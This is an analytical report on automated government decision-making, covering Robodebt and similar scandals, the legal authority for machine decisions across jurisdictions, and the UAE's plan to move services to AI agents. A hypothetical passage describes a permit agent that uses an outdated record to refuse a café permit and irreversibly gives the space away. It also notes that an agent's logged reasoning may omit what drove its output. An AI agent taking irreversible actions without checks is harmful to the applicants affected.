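None of these governments lost control because a neural network was too complex to understand. Robodebt's formula was simple arithmetic, and HMRC's staff knew the travel data was faulty before they used it. The Dutch model was the closest to a black box, but the ruinous repayments came from a legal rule that judges had approved.

Secrecy and poor explanation helped these errors last. If an Australian notice had stated "we assumed that you earned A$500 in each of these fortnights", many recipients would have spotted the error at once. Michigan's claimants needed to know what evidence the agency had against them. Opacity mattered most in Arkansas, where neither the nurses nor their patients could see why care hours had fallen, and the faults emerged only in court. But opacity did not cause the errors. The same error reached everyone because one calculation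 had replaced many separate judgements.

Starting with a small number of cases limits how many people an error can reach, even when nobody understands the system well. At 50 cases a week, HMRC would have needed more than nine years to reach the 23,794 people whose payments it suspended in about three months. But a pilot protects people only if the agency then expands the system it tested, and HMRC expanded a different process.

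Moving the burden of proof to recipients under Robodebt was a policy choice. It meant that a missing payslip cost the recipient money instead of weakening the government's case. A better explanation would have told recipients which payslip to look for, but they might still not have had it. An Australian Senate inquiry pointed out that the department had a conflict of interest, because it recovered more money when people found it harder to prove their true income.

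Governments also removed or overruled the people who could have stopped the errors. Michigan took staff out of fraud findings, and Arkansas kept its nurses but took away their authority over the hours of care. In Australia, lawyers had already explained to the department why its method was unlawful, so an explainable system would have made no difference. Automation bias is also irrelevant when managers have decided that officials will not review the output or that their objections don't count.

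The evidence on political pressure is strongest for Australia. The 2015 budget projected A$1.5 billion in savings from the scheme, and the 2018 budget extended it to collect another A$373 million, well after public criticism had begun. Catherine Holmes, the royal commissioner, called averaging "patently unreliable" in a preface that appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. Her commission criticised Scott Morrison, the minister who oversaw the scheme's introduction, for misleading the cabinet. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared him, finding that he had relied on misleading advice from his department, but concluded that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

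The link is weaker in Michigan. Steve Gray, who exposed the false accusations as an advocate and later ran the state unemployment agency, told Bridge Michigan that low take-up of benefits "was baked into the system". The share of unemployed people receiving benefits fell from 40% to 27% by 2019, but the state had restricted eligibility by law two years before it adopted MiDAS, so the fall doesn't show how much the software contributed. In the UK, HMRC expected to save £14 for every £1 it spent, when the usual government minimum is £3. But the auditors attribute the dropped tax check to staffing and weak oversight, not to an order to save more.

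More complex systems could make errors like these harder to undo. The Australian government could find the affected debts and reduce them all to zero because averaging was a single identifiable fault. If a large model had calculated the debts from hundreds of pieces of information, each debt could have been wrong for a different reason, and a court ruling that one was unlawful would not necessarily have shown which others to cancel.

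## Which decisions the law lets a machine make

Software can apply a rule correctly and still have no legal power to decide the case. When legislation gives a particular official the power to make a decision, a refusal by anyone or anything else may have no legal force, even if it is sensible.

### One licence refusal

Suppose a 31-year-old woman applies for a licence to work as a security guard. Under an invented statute, the Licensing Commissioner "may" license an adult who has completed an approved course and is a "fit and proper person", if granting the licence is in the public interest. The applicant has completed the course and has one conviction, for shoplifting at 19. The agency's software rejects her application.

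Authority is the legal power to make the decision. The statute gives it to the commissioner, who can't read every application and so delegates it to staff. A computer program isn't a member of staff, so unless legislation lets the commissioner use a program to decide, the applicant can argue that nobody with the power to refuse her has done so. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), tells agencies that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision. The legislation must also identify, by position, the person ultimately responsible, usually by treating the computer's decision as that person's own.

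Discretion is an official's legal freedom to choose between outcomes by weighing the circumstances. The word "may" gives the commissioner this freedom. "Fit and proper" requires a slightly different judgement, because the official decides whether the applicant meets a standard rather than what to do once she has met it. In both cases the official has to consider this particular applicant, including the 12 years since the theft.

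An agency with a duty to give reasons must explain which facts it found and why they led to the refusal. "You are not a fit and proper person" only repeats the conclusion. "Your theft conviction outweighs your later record because guards have unsupervised access to stock" gives the applicant something to dispute and lets a court check what the agency considered. English and Australian courts recognise no general duty to give reasons, so in those countries the duty usually comes from the statute governing the decision.

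### Fixed rules and judgements

Whether someone completed a training course has one right answer. The software checks the training register for their name, as an official would, and if the register is wrong, their certificate proves it. The legislature has already decided that the course matters, so the software makes no choice of its own.

To automate "fit and proper", a programmer has to replace it with something a computer can calculate. One option is to refuse everyone with a conviction. This treats applicants consistently, but it unlawfully "fetters" the discretion by applying a fixed policy where the law requires someone to consider each case. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists this among the problems that Australian Senate committees look for in bills. An agency could avoid fettering the discretion by letting the software approve applicants with clean records and send everyone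 else to an official.

Another option is to train a model on past applications. It can weigh many facts together, but it predicts what earlier officials would have done, or how likely the applicant is to reoffend. Neither is quite what the commissioner must decide under the statute. The model also can't take into account a fact that isn't among its inputs, such as that the applicant stole food while homeless.

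Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, argue that AI can rarely assess individual circumstances with any nuance, however sophisticated it is. This claim may be too strong for large language models, which can at least read a letter explaining an unusual theft. An agency could test how well they weigh the explanation. Even if they do it well, someone must still be accountable for deciding how much a theft from 12 years ago should count.

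Brennan and colleagues would generally keep discretion with people but allow an exception where automation clearly benefits the person affected. The exception works well for decisions such as waiving a late fee, but less well for security licences, because approving a dangerous guard benefits him while putting the people he guards at risk.

Rules can also be hard to tell apart from judgements. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel treats deciding whether someone has "appropriate qualifications" as a judgement. If our applicant had taken her course abroad, an official might have to decide whether it was equivalent to the approved one.

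### Whether an automated letter is a decision

In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. He asked the office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a template system, which produced a letter that the official didn't read before it went out. The letter said the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then pursued him for the remaining interest, because the official had never decided whether to cancel it.

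In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled two to one against the taxpayer. All three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. But the majority held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The official had sent the letter without reaching any conclusion about the interest.

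Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the official was following the agency's normal practices and whether the outside world would understand the result as a decision. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong and the official signs without checking. An agency could not disown that letter by saying the official had meant something else. Kerr also thought the expectation that decisions involve human thought might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

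The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare, because the letter did not reflect what the official intended. Kerr doubted this, given how much agencies now combine human and automated work. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it saw too little prospect of success, as Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

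Taken literally, the majority's test means that a computer's refusal of the security licence is not a decision if nobody thought about the application. That might help the applicant, because her application would still be open, but it might also leave her with nothing to appeal. Someone who receives an automated approval is worse off, because the agency might later claim it never approved anything.

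The ruling may not reach that far, because the majority said its test was a general statement that might not suit every issue, and the case concerned an erroneous letter rather than a system designed to make decisions. *Deliberation and automation*, an article that uses the case to examine automated decisions, argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision" in Australia's judicial review statute. Kerr's approach is fairer to the public, because people can read a letter but can't know what an official was thinking.

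Parliament can avoid the problem by legislating that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. According to Brennan and colleagues, Australian Acts contained 46 such provisions by 2024, many without safeguards.

### Australia's unfinished reform

In 2023, the Robodebt royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The government held a public consultation that ended in January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026, the government announced that it would develop a framework, as Pollock (2026) reports in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, but the government is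 unlikely to support it and is still consulting, according to a news report on her website, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

Parliament has passed a bill creating new automation powers for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for disabled people. The bill became law on 20 August, according to Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore?* (2026). The government argues that the scheme's agency needs automation to serve hundreds of thousands of people reliably (Australian Department of Health, *Revised Explanatory Memorandum*, 2026).

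As introduced, the bill covered far more than decisions made by fixed rules. Brennan and colleagues objected that it would let computer programs exercise discretion, make evaluative judgements or form "a state of mind", which they believed no Australian law had explicitly allowed before. The agency's chief executive would write a procedure limiting automation to the objective parts of such decisions, but Parliament could not veto that procedure. Only the chief executive personally could use the bill's power to replace a computer's wrong decision.

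According to the Australian Department of Health's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the government added a requirement to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. A week's notice may help disability organisations prepare, but it doesn't give anyone the power to correct a wrong decision.

In Australia's aged-care system, human assessors interview older people but have to accept the level of funding that a computer tool produces. The health department received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's results. The Senate has voted for the tool to support assessors' professional judgement rather than replace it, though the bill had not passed the lower house when iTnews published *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

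### Germany's line at discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the official has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation" (room for judgement that courts will not fully review). Under this rule, legislation could let software refuse applicants who haven't taken the course, because the commissioner has no choice about them. The commissioner may choose whether to license our applicant, so software could not refuse her by itself.

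The rule excludes fewer judgements than it appears to. German courts treat some vague terms as having one right answer, which judges can review in full. Officials therefore have no margin of appreciation when they apply such a term, even though applying it takes judgement. Tax and social security have their own rules, which allow full automation unless something about the case calls for an official to handle it, so much depends on whether the software detects unusual cases.

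### Article 22 and two credit scores

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by a law that protects the person's rights and interests. Governments mostly rely on the last exception. Unlike the German rule, Article 22 does not distinguish between decisions that follow fixed rules and decisions that involve discretion.

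The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person nominally approve an automated decision. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving their credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

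The case concerned a private loan, but the reasoning could apply to a licensing agency that buys risk scores from a contractor. If the agency's officials refuse almost everyone with a high score, the contractor may be making automated decisions even though an official signs every refusal. It is still uncertain how heavily officials must rely on a score before it counts as an automated decision.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned what the scoring company must tell people about such a score. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used her data. Giving her a complex formula would not meet that requirement, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might. If the scoring company claims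 that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests. The Houston teachers would therefore have had a stronger claim in Europe.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the article would become a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

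The EU's data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion on the package in February, according to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the prohibition in principle and make clear that people can invoke Article 22 themselves. Member states have been commenting on a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus*. The contract change matters more to banks than to governments, which don't issue licences or benefits by contract. Replacing the right with a list of permissions could affect both banks and governments.

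### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it. Organisations may generally make significant decisions that are solely automated if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use specially protected data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which should make it harder for organisations to avoid the safeguards by having someone nominally approve the decision.

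For most decisions, this moves the protection from before the decision to after it. The woman who wants a security licence could ask for a person to review her refusal, but she might lose a job offer while she waited. The table compares her position under the four sets of rules.

| Rules | Software refuses an applicant who has not taken the course | Software refuses our applicant as not fit and proper |
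|---|---|---|
| Australian administrative law | Needs a statute that authorises it | Needs a statute, and raises concerns about fettering |
| German administrative law | Lawful if legislation permits it | Unlawful, because the commissioner has discretion |
| EU data protection law | Needs a law with suitable safeguards | Needs a law with suitable safeguards |
| UK data protection law | Lawful with safeguards | Lawful with safeguards, but stricter if it uses data such as health records |

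The last two rows cover only data protection. A UK agency that meets those conditions still needs authority under the licensing statute.

### Citron against Coglianese and Lehr

American lawyers have debated the same problem in terms of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation erodes it in two ways. A person may not learn the reasons for a decision against her, so she can't prepare for a hearing. And when programmers translate a policy into code, they can change it without the public procedure that agencies normally follow to make rules. In Colorado, for example, programmers put hundreds of incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

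Citron accepts some automation, but she wants systems to record the rules behind each decision and hearing officers to explain how far they relied on the computer. She would leave decisions that depend on flexible standards to people. Caputo has since proposed applying Citron's point about hidden rule-making to AI models. An agency would have to go through a new legal process if an update changed a model so much that it effectively amended the rule the model applies.

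Cary Coglianese and David Lehr take a more favourable view in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), arguing that machine learning can fit existing American law if agencies use it responsibly. They say officials keep their authority because they choose what the model should optimise. Courts already decide due process claims with the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. A more accurate model should do well on this test. Coglianese and Lehr also think an agency can justify its model by explaining the model's purpose and data and showing how well it performs.

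Coglianese and Lehr disagree with Citron partly because they had different systems in mind. Citron mainly criticised hand-written rules that programmers got wrong, while Coglianese and Lehr discussed models that learn from data. Their views conflict more directly over an accurate model that can't produce reasons specific to the case.

Suppose officials refuse 2,000 security licences a year and are wrong in 10% of cases. A model also refuses 2,000 but is wrong in only 4%. Officials give specific reasons, so appeals correct 70% of their mistakes. Applicants whom the model refuses learn only that it performs well overall, so appeals correct 20%:

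*wrong refusals left by officials = 2,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 60*

*wrong refusals left by the model = 2,000 × 0.04 × 0.80 = 64*

The model makes 120 fewer mistakes but leaves slightly more people wrongly refused after appeals. This supports Citron's concern and is consistent with the *Mathews* test, which also weighs the value of giving reasons. But the result depends on the appeal rates. If the agency gave applicants enough information for appeals to correct half the model's mistakes, only 40 would remain. Even if appeals corrected only 20% of them, far fewer people would be wrongly refused in the first place, which matters to anyone who needs the licence this month.

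The calculation also assumes that someone can tell which refusals were wrong. That is easy for the training course, and an agency can eventually learn which guards committed crimes, though it learns much less about the people it refused. Agencies have no similar record of what was in the public interest, so a model that matches past officials' views on that question 96% of the time isn't necessarily right 96% of the time. Coglianese and Lehr's argument is therefore strongest where the law sets a measurable goal. For discretionary decisions, the reasons are most of what a court can review, so evidence that the model performs well overall can't replace them.

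### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, the government's purchasing of goods and services. Diella had begun as a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. Rama promised it would make public tenders free of corruption.

Diella is not legally a minister. Albania's constitution allows only people who could serve in parliament to become ministers, so the president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. If Diella recommends a winning bid, an official or public body with the power to award the contract must approve the recommendation. Any electronic signature the software adds can only represent that official or body.

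A losing bidder would likewise have to challenge the public body, because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay compensation. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Caputo distinguishes between knowing who is responsible for a government action and understanding the reasons for it. Rama's formal responsibility provides only the first. Choosing the cheapest bid that meets a fixed specification needs little explanation, but if Diella compared the quality of two hospital designs, the losing architect might not know what to argue in a lawsuit, even knowing whom to sue.

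## The move from supervised tools to AI agents

Laws on automated decisions mostly concern the moment when somebody grants or refuses an application. An AI agent also acts before and after that moment. It writes to people, searches records, takes payments and closes files, and any of these actions can help or harm an applicant before anyone formally decides her case.

### A permit application handled by an agent

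Suppose a café owner asks her city for a permit to put four tables on the pavement, and the city requires the tables to leave two metres clear for pedestrians.

A supervised tool prepares the file for an official. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) describes one that fills in a checklist of more than 80 mandatory items for each application and leaves the decision to people. A wrong entry harms the applicant only if an official relies on it.

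An agent receives the goal of settling an application and works through it by itself. People can still step in at each stage if the city designs the process that way.

| Stage | What the agent does | Where a person could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reads the form and plan, asks for a missing insurance certificate | The owner confirms what the agent has recorded |
| Checks | Looks up the pavement's width and calculates the space left | An official settles any conflict between records |
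| Consultation | Writes to neighbours and summarises their replies | An official reads the objections |
| Decision | Grants or refuses the permit | An official approves every decision, or only refusals |
| Action | Takes or refunds the fee, updates the city's map | Staff can cancel during a waiting period |
| Afterwards | Sends reminders and renews the permit | An official reopens the case if the owner objects |

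Suppose the pavement is 3.4 metres wide and the tables take up 1.2, leaving 2.2 metres. The city's street record predates the last widening and gives the width as 3.0 metres, so the agent calculates that only 1.8 metres would remain. With the supervised tool, the wrong width would have been just one incorrect line in a file. The agent instead refuses the permit, refunds the fee and gives part of the space to the restaurant next door. When the owner complains a week later, the restaurant has already bought its tables.

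An official who approves only the final decision may well miss this, because he sees a remaining width of 1.8 metres and a rule applied correctly. He is more likely to catch it if the agent must stop whenever two sources disagree. The owner's plan shows 3.4 metres and the record shows 3.0, and he can check which is right with a tape measure.

Speed is another problem. An agent might receive an application and refuse it within two minutes, too fast for someone monitoring hundreds of cases to intervene. A human on the loop can do little unless the agent waits, perhaps for a day, before taking a step that is hard to undo.

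### The UAE's plan for half of its federal government

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that AI models could already run a series of actions "without human intervention". He also said the government would assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopted the new standards. A few weeks later, Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) described the target as models capable of "making decisions independently".

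The April announcement does not define when a service counts as converted, so the difficulty of the target depends on the definition. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the lender Reem Finance, thinks 50% is achievable if it includes services that AI only assists, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*. He expects trust, governance and accountability to hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

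The UAE cabinet approved the first services in May. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* lists four categories (services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public) but no individual services. Every ministry must form a team, led by its minister, to carry out the change. These teams also set the targets and progress indicators, so ministers whose own assessment depends on adoption help choose how the government measures it.

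At the same meeting the cabinet launched a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. It has separate tracks for leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce and people who will train others. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports that about half of federal employees had finished by October and that the rest have until August 2027. Nine technology companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, will help, according to Ata's *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*. Suppliers know their products well but have little reason to teach officials when not to use them.

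#### Later statements on human control

Officials have since put more emphasis on people. In June the minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, said that agentic AI "does not replace people", according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. That month his ministry and the Presidential Court each presented plans to convert 75% of their own work to agentic AI. Under a design guide issued in August, agencies are to get the customer's approval before an agent acts, pass exceptional cases to a specialist employee, and let customers object or correct mistakes (Khaleej Times, *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI*, 2026).

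Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, gave the most specific limits in October. He said officials had mapped every government service and found that about 70% were suitable for some use of AI, while the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%. To reach 50% of all services, the government must convert about five in every seven of those it considers suitable.

Al Olama also described a "control tower" that every federal agent must connect to. It logs each action and "thought", and people and AI systems audit the agents continuously. If an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible. Agents may not make decisions that affect a person's livelihood, which he called a "red line" in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*.

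That line will be difficult to draw. Al Olama gave passport renewal as an example of a low-risk service. But the government's new public assistant, Mira, will start with work permits as well as passports, according to The National's *UAE unveils government AI assistant called Mira to boost public services* (2026), and a foreign worker whose permit lapses can lose their job. The government could follow its rule by letting an agent file or approve renewals and sending every possible refusal to an official. Without an arrangement like that, the rule would exclude some of the first services the government plans to offer.

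The control tower's log of actions should help investigators find errors in records, such as the café's outdated pavement width. The logged "thoughts" are weaker evidence because a model's written reasoning can omit part of what produced its answer. Even a perfect log can't prevent mistakes if nobody reads it until someone complains.

### What is running in the UAE

The systems that officials have announced, demonstrated and put into service are at very different stages.

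| System | Government | Status by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant for human resources | Federal | Launched in September 2025 for government employees |
| Agents for procurement, tax audits, customer service and IT support | Federal | Launched in May 2026, mostly to help staff |
| Mira | Federal | Demonstrated, with public launch due in March 2027 |
| TAMM AutoGov | Abu Dhabi | Renews certain licences and medical appointments automatically |
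| Trade licence renewal | Ajman | First completed transaction announced in July 2026 |
| Electricity and water services | Dubai | Authority reports converting 16 of 21 services |

The four agents launched in May are the closest thing to a first result of the federal plan, and they are less autonomous than the April wording suggests. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes a procurement agent that supports purchasing teams, a tax agent that improves data checks and reviews, and a customer service agent that finds information for human staff. Only the fourth, an IT agent, seems to manage anything itself, and it also assists technical teams.

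The human resources assistant does carry out procedures without a person. It launched with 108 services for more than 50,000 federal employees, according to Arabian Business' *UAE rolls out AI-powered HR Assistant to serve 50,000 federal employees*. But it is older than the plan and serves the government's own staff.

Most of the agents that complete transactions for the public belong to individual emirates, so they do not show how far the federal government has progressed. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a survey by the state news agency WAM, lists the examples from Abu Dhabi, Ajman and Dubai. It also reports that Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform processes 95% of requests "using AI", which could mean anything from sorting a message to completing a renewal. Of the 16 services that Dubai's electricity and water authority converted, 13 rely on the same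 payment reconciliation framework, so the total may largely reflect one piece of software.

Mira has so far only been demonstrated. At its unveiling on 23 November, it checked a family's passports, found the expired ones, submitted renewals and returned reference numbers, according to Gulf News' *Meet Mira*. The reference numbers show that Mira filed the applications, but not whether an official or a machine will decide them. The government intends to put every service on Mira before the end of 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE to launch AI assistant Mira for government services in March 2027* (2026).

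These claims all come from the authorities themselves and include no error rates or counts of how often a person had to take over. The federal government is building agents, but public evidence doesn't yet show that they make decisions in a large share of its services.

### The criticism by Ramos and Stojmenova Duh

Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh called the plan "reckless" in a commentary published soon after its announcement. Ramos oversaw the development of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and Stojmenova Duh was Slovenia's minister of digital transformation.

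They cite the Dutch childcare scandal, Robodebt and the home care cuts in Arkansas, each involving one system in one agency, and ask what would happen if such systems handled half of all government services. They argue that one fault in an agent could harm thousands of people before anyone notices. An agent also builds each step on the last, so by the time the harm is visible nobody can trace its cause. Citizens then have to prove their innocence, which is hardest for people with little time, money or legal help.

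None of the three precedents involved an AI agent, and officials chose much of what made them so harmful, including the Dutch repayment rule and the burden of proof in Australia. An agency could use agents and still keep the burden of proof on itself. The argument about scale does apply to agents, and the argument about sequences is the most specific to them. The UAE's logs may partly address the second argument, though a log will be easier to interpret when the agent misread one measurement than when it weighed 20 letters from neighbours.

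Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe three people the plan could harm: a mother whose childcare benefit stops, a widow whose pension stops, and a migrant worker whose residency renewal fails because the system cannot interpret his employer's filings. Al Olama's later rule on livelihoods should keep agents from deciding the first two cases, but residency services are in Mira's first batch.

They also object that speed of adoption is "a vendor's metric". Al Olama said in October that the government judges its AI by whether people's quality of life improves. That is a better goal, but if ministers' assessments still depend on speed, a minister who delays an unsafe agent may be rated lower for it.

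### Staff cuts, cost and rising capability

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because his department no longer had the staff or contract support for it. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas would instead have AI tools do the work and report back.

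Rojas was giving his own view as someone working in IT security, not announcing a policy on farm loans or food aid. He said agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role. They should run without a person only where the agency has a strong risk management framework, has analysed its networks, and keeps a protected zone between its internal systems and the outside. Staff would monitor the networks and tools continuously.

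These are sensible ways to contain an agent that malfunctions or is attacked. They would not have helped the café owner, because her city's agent used only records it had permission to use. At the same event Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop, so officials who work on federal IT disagree with one another.

Governments that have not cut staff still face pressure to save money by using AI agents. The UAE lists lower operating costs among its aims. Dubai has approved 93 agents to free up 812,000 working hours and save Dh151 million (about $41 million), according to Saseendran in *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services*. That is about Dh186 per hour, so the Dh151 million may be the value of staff time rather than money Dubai will stop spending.

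Agents are also getting better. A digital strategy director at the Library of Congress told the October conference that many AI tools had improved dramatically in a year. *Governing with agentic AI* argues that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. When an agent makes fewer mistakes, its reviewers find fewer, and a manager with a tight budget may see the reviewers as the easiest cost to cut.

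Surveys and forecasts are weak evidence of how far governments have moved to AI agents. *Where should governments start with agentic AI?* (Ommundsen, 2026) cites a survey in which 90% of 350 public organisations planned to explore or deploy agentic AI within two to three years. However, "exploring" agents can involve as little as attending a presentation, and Capgemini, the consultancy that ran the survey, sells this kind of work. Capgemini also collaborated on the World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), which places half of 70 government functions in its high or medium readiness groups. The research firm Gartner forecasts that companies and agencies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, which suggests slower adoption, but neither the forecast nor the survey counts actual systems.

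### Floods of AI-written applications

AI also makes it easier for the public to submit applications and appeals to governments. A person who would once have given up on a complicated appeal can now ask a chatbot to write it. Suppose an office can decide 1,000 applications a week and receives 950. If AI increases applications by 20%, the office receives 1,140 a week, and its backlog grows by 140 a week, or 7,280 a year.

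Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for evidence of AI-driven surges in demand for government services in 12 countries. They began with 2,288 candidate services and kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made applying easier, demand had changed in a way consistent with that, and an official or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. That left 84 cases in 11 countries. Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of them.

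In 87% of the cases, people used language models to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Schmitz and his co-authors do not claim to have proved that AI caused the surges. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release, and policy changes or economic trouble can also raise demand. The researchers may also have missed cases, because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose more easily than a form that an agent filled in.

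Flooding has had moderate effects so far. Governments introduced AI tools in response to 21 of the 84 cases, added fees or other obstacles in 14, and made small changes to the service in 13. Nearly all the AI tools handle one step, such as analysing public comments or detecting fake medical certificates. Flooding has therefore mainly led governments to add supervised tools, and there is little sign yet that it has led them to hand whole decisions over to AI.

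Larger surges could change that. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to fall back on fees, limits and in-person appointments because these are quick to introduce, though they deter poorer people and those who struggle with digital services. Many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications, which would leave benefits offices there with fewer ways to reduce demand. Those offices might face the most pressure to use agents, even though a wrong decision can leave an applicant without income.

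### Legal limits and old records

Legal limits on automated decisions slow adoption, but an agent can block an application without formally refusing it. If the café owner sends her insurance certificate two days late, the city's agent can accept it or close her application as incomplete. A rule that only officials may refuse applications might not cover the closure, even though it also leaves her without a permit. An agency that wants people to make refusals should apply the rule to any step that ends an application.

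Old data systems may be a bigger practical obstacle. Roushdy told Computer Weekly that fragmented older systems and uneven data could slow the UAE. When two departments' records conflict, an official can phone a colleague, but an agent may use whichever record it finds first. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC thinks the UAE already has most of the computing capacity it needs but will take several years to redesign its policies and processes. Governments with weaker infrastructure will probably find the shift to agents even harder.

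### Reliability over many steps

A small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over a long process. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and every step has to be right, its chance of completing *n* steps is:

*chance of success = pⁿ*

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step of a 20-step permit would make at least one error in about 18 of every 100 permits, because 0.99²⁰ is about 0.82. At 99.9% per step, it would make errors in about two. The last column assumes that a check finds 80% of the errors in time for the agent to correct them.

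| Success at each step | Number of steps | Whole process correct, no checking | Whole process correct, 80% of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20 | 82% | 96% |
| 99% | 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 20 | 98% | 99.6% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 90% | 98% |

The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but in practice they often cluster in the same cases. If an applicant's name appears differently in three databases, every lookup may go wrong, while most applicants have no trouble at all. For the same average error rate, clustering lets more applications go through without a mistake, but the same people, those with unusual records, face repeated failures.

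Correcting errors helps a great deal, as the table shows, but only if the check has an independent way to find them. A second agent that reads the same outdated street record will agree with the first. The check also has to come before any step that is hard to reverse, such as giving the restaurant the space.

Developers and researchers often measure agents by the length of task they can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. Half is far too low for issuing permits. Take an illustrative agent that succeeds at half of all ten-hour tasks, and assume it is equally likely to fail in each minute of work:

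*chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ 10 hours)*

This agent would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 3.2 hours, but it would reach 99% only on tasks that take about nine minutes. Real agents will not follow the formula exactly, because some parts of a task are much harder than others. Still, an agency should ask for a supplier's results at the success rate its service needs, because an agent with an impressive figure for long tasks may fail half of them.

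A more capable agent is not necessarily more dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that improvements in reliability lagged behind improvements in accuracy across the models it tested. When agents repeated a task, they tended to choose similar kinds of action but carry them out in a different order. The order may not matter when an agent is gathering documents, but it does if the agent sometimes takes the café owner's fee before checking whether tables are allowed on her street.

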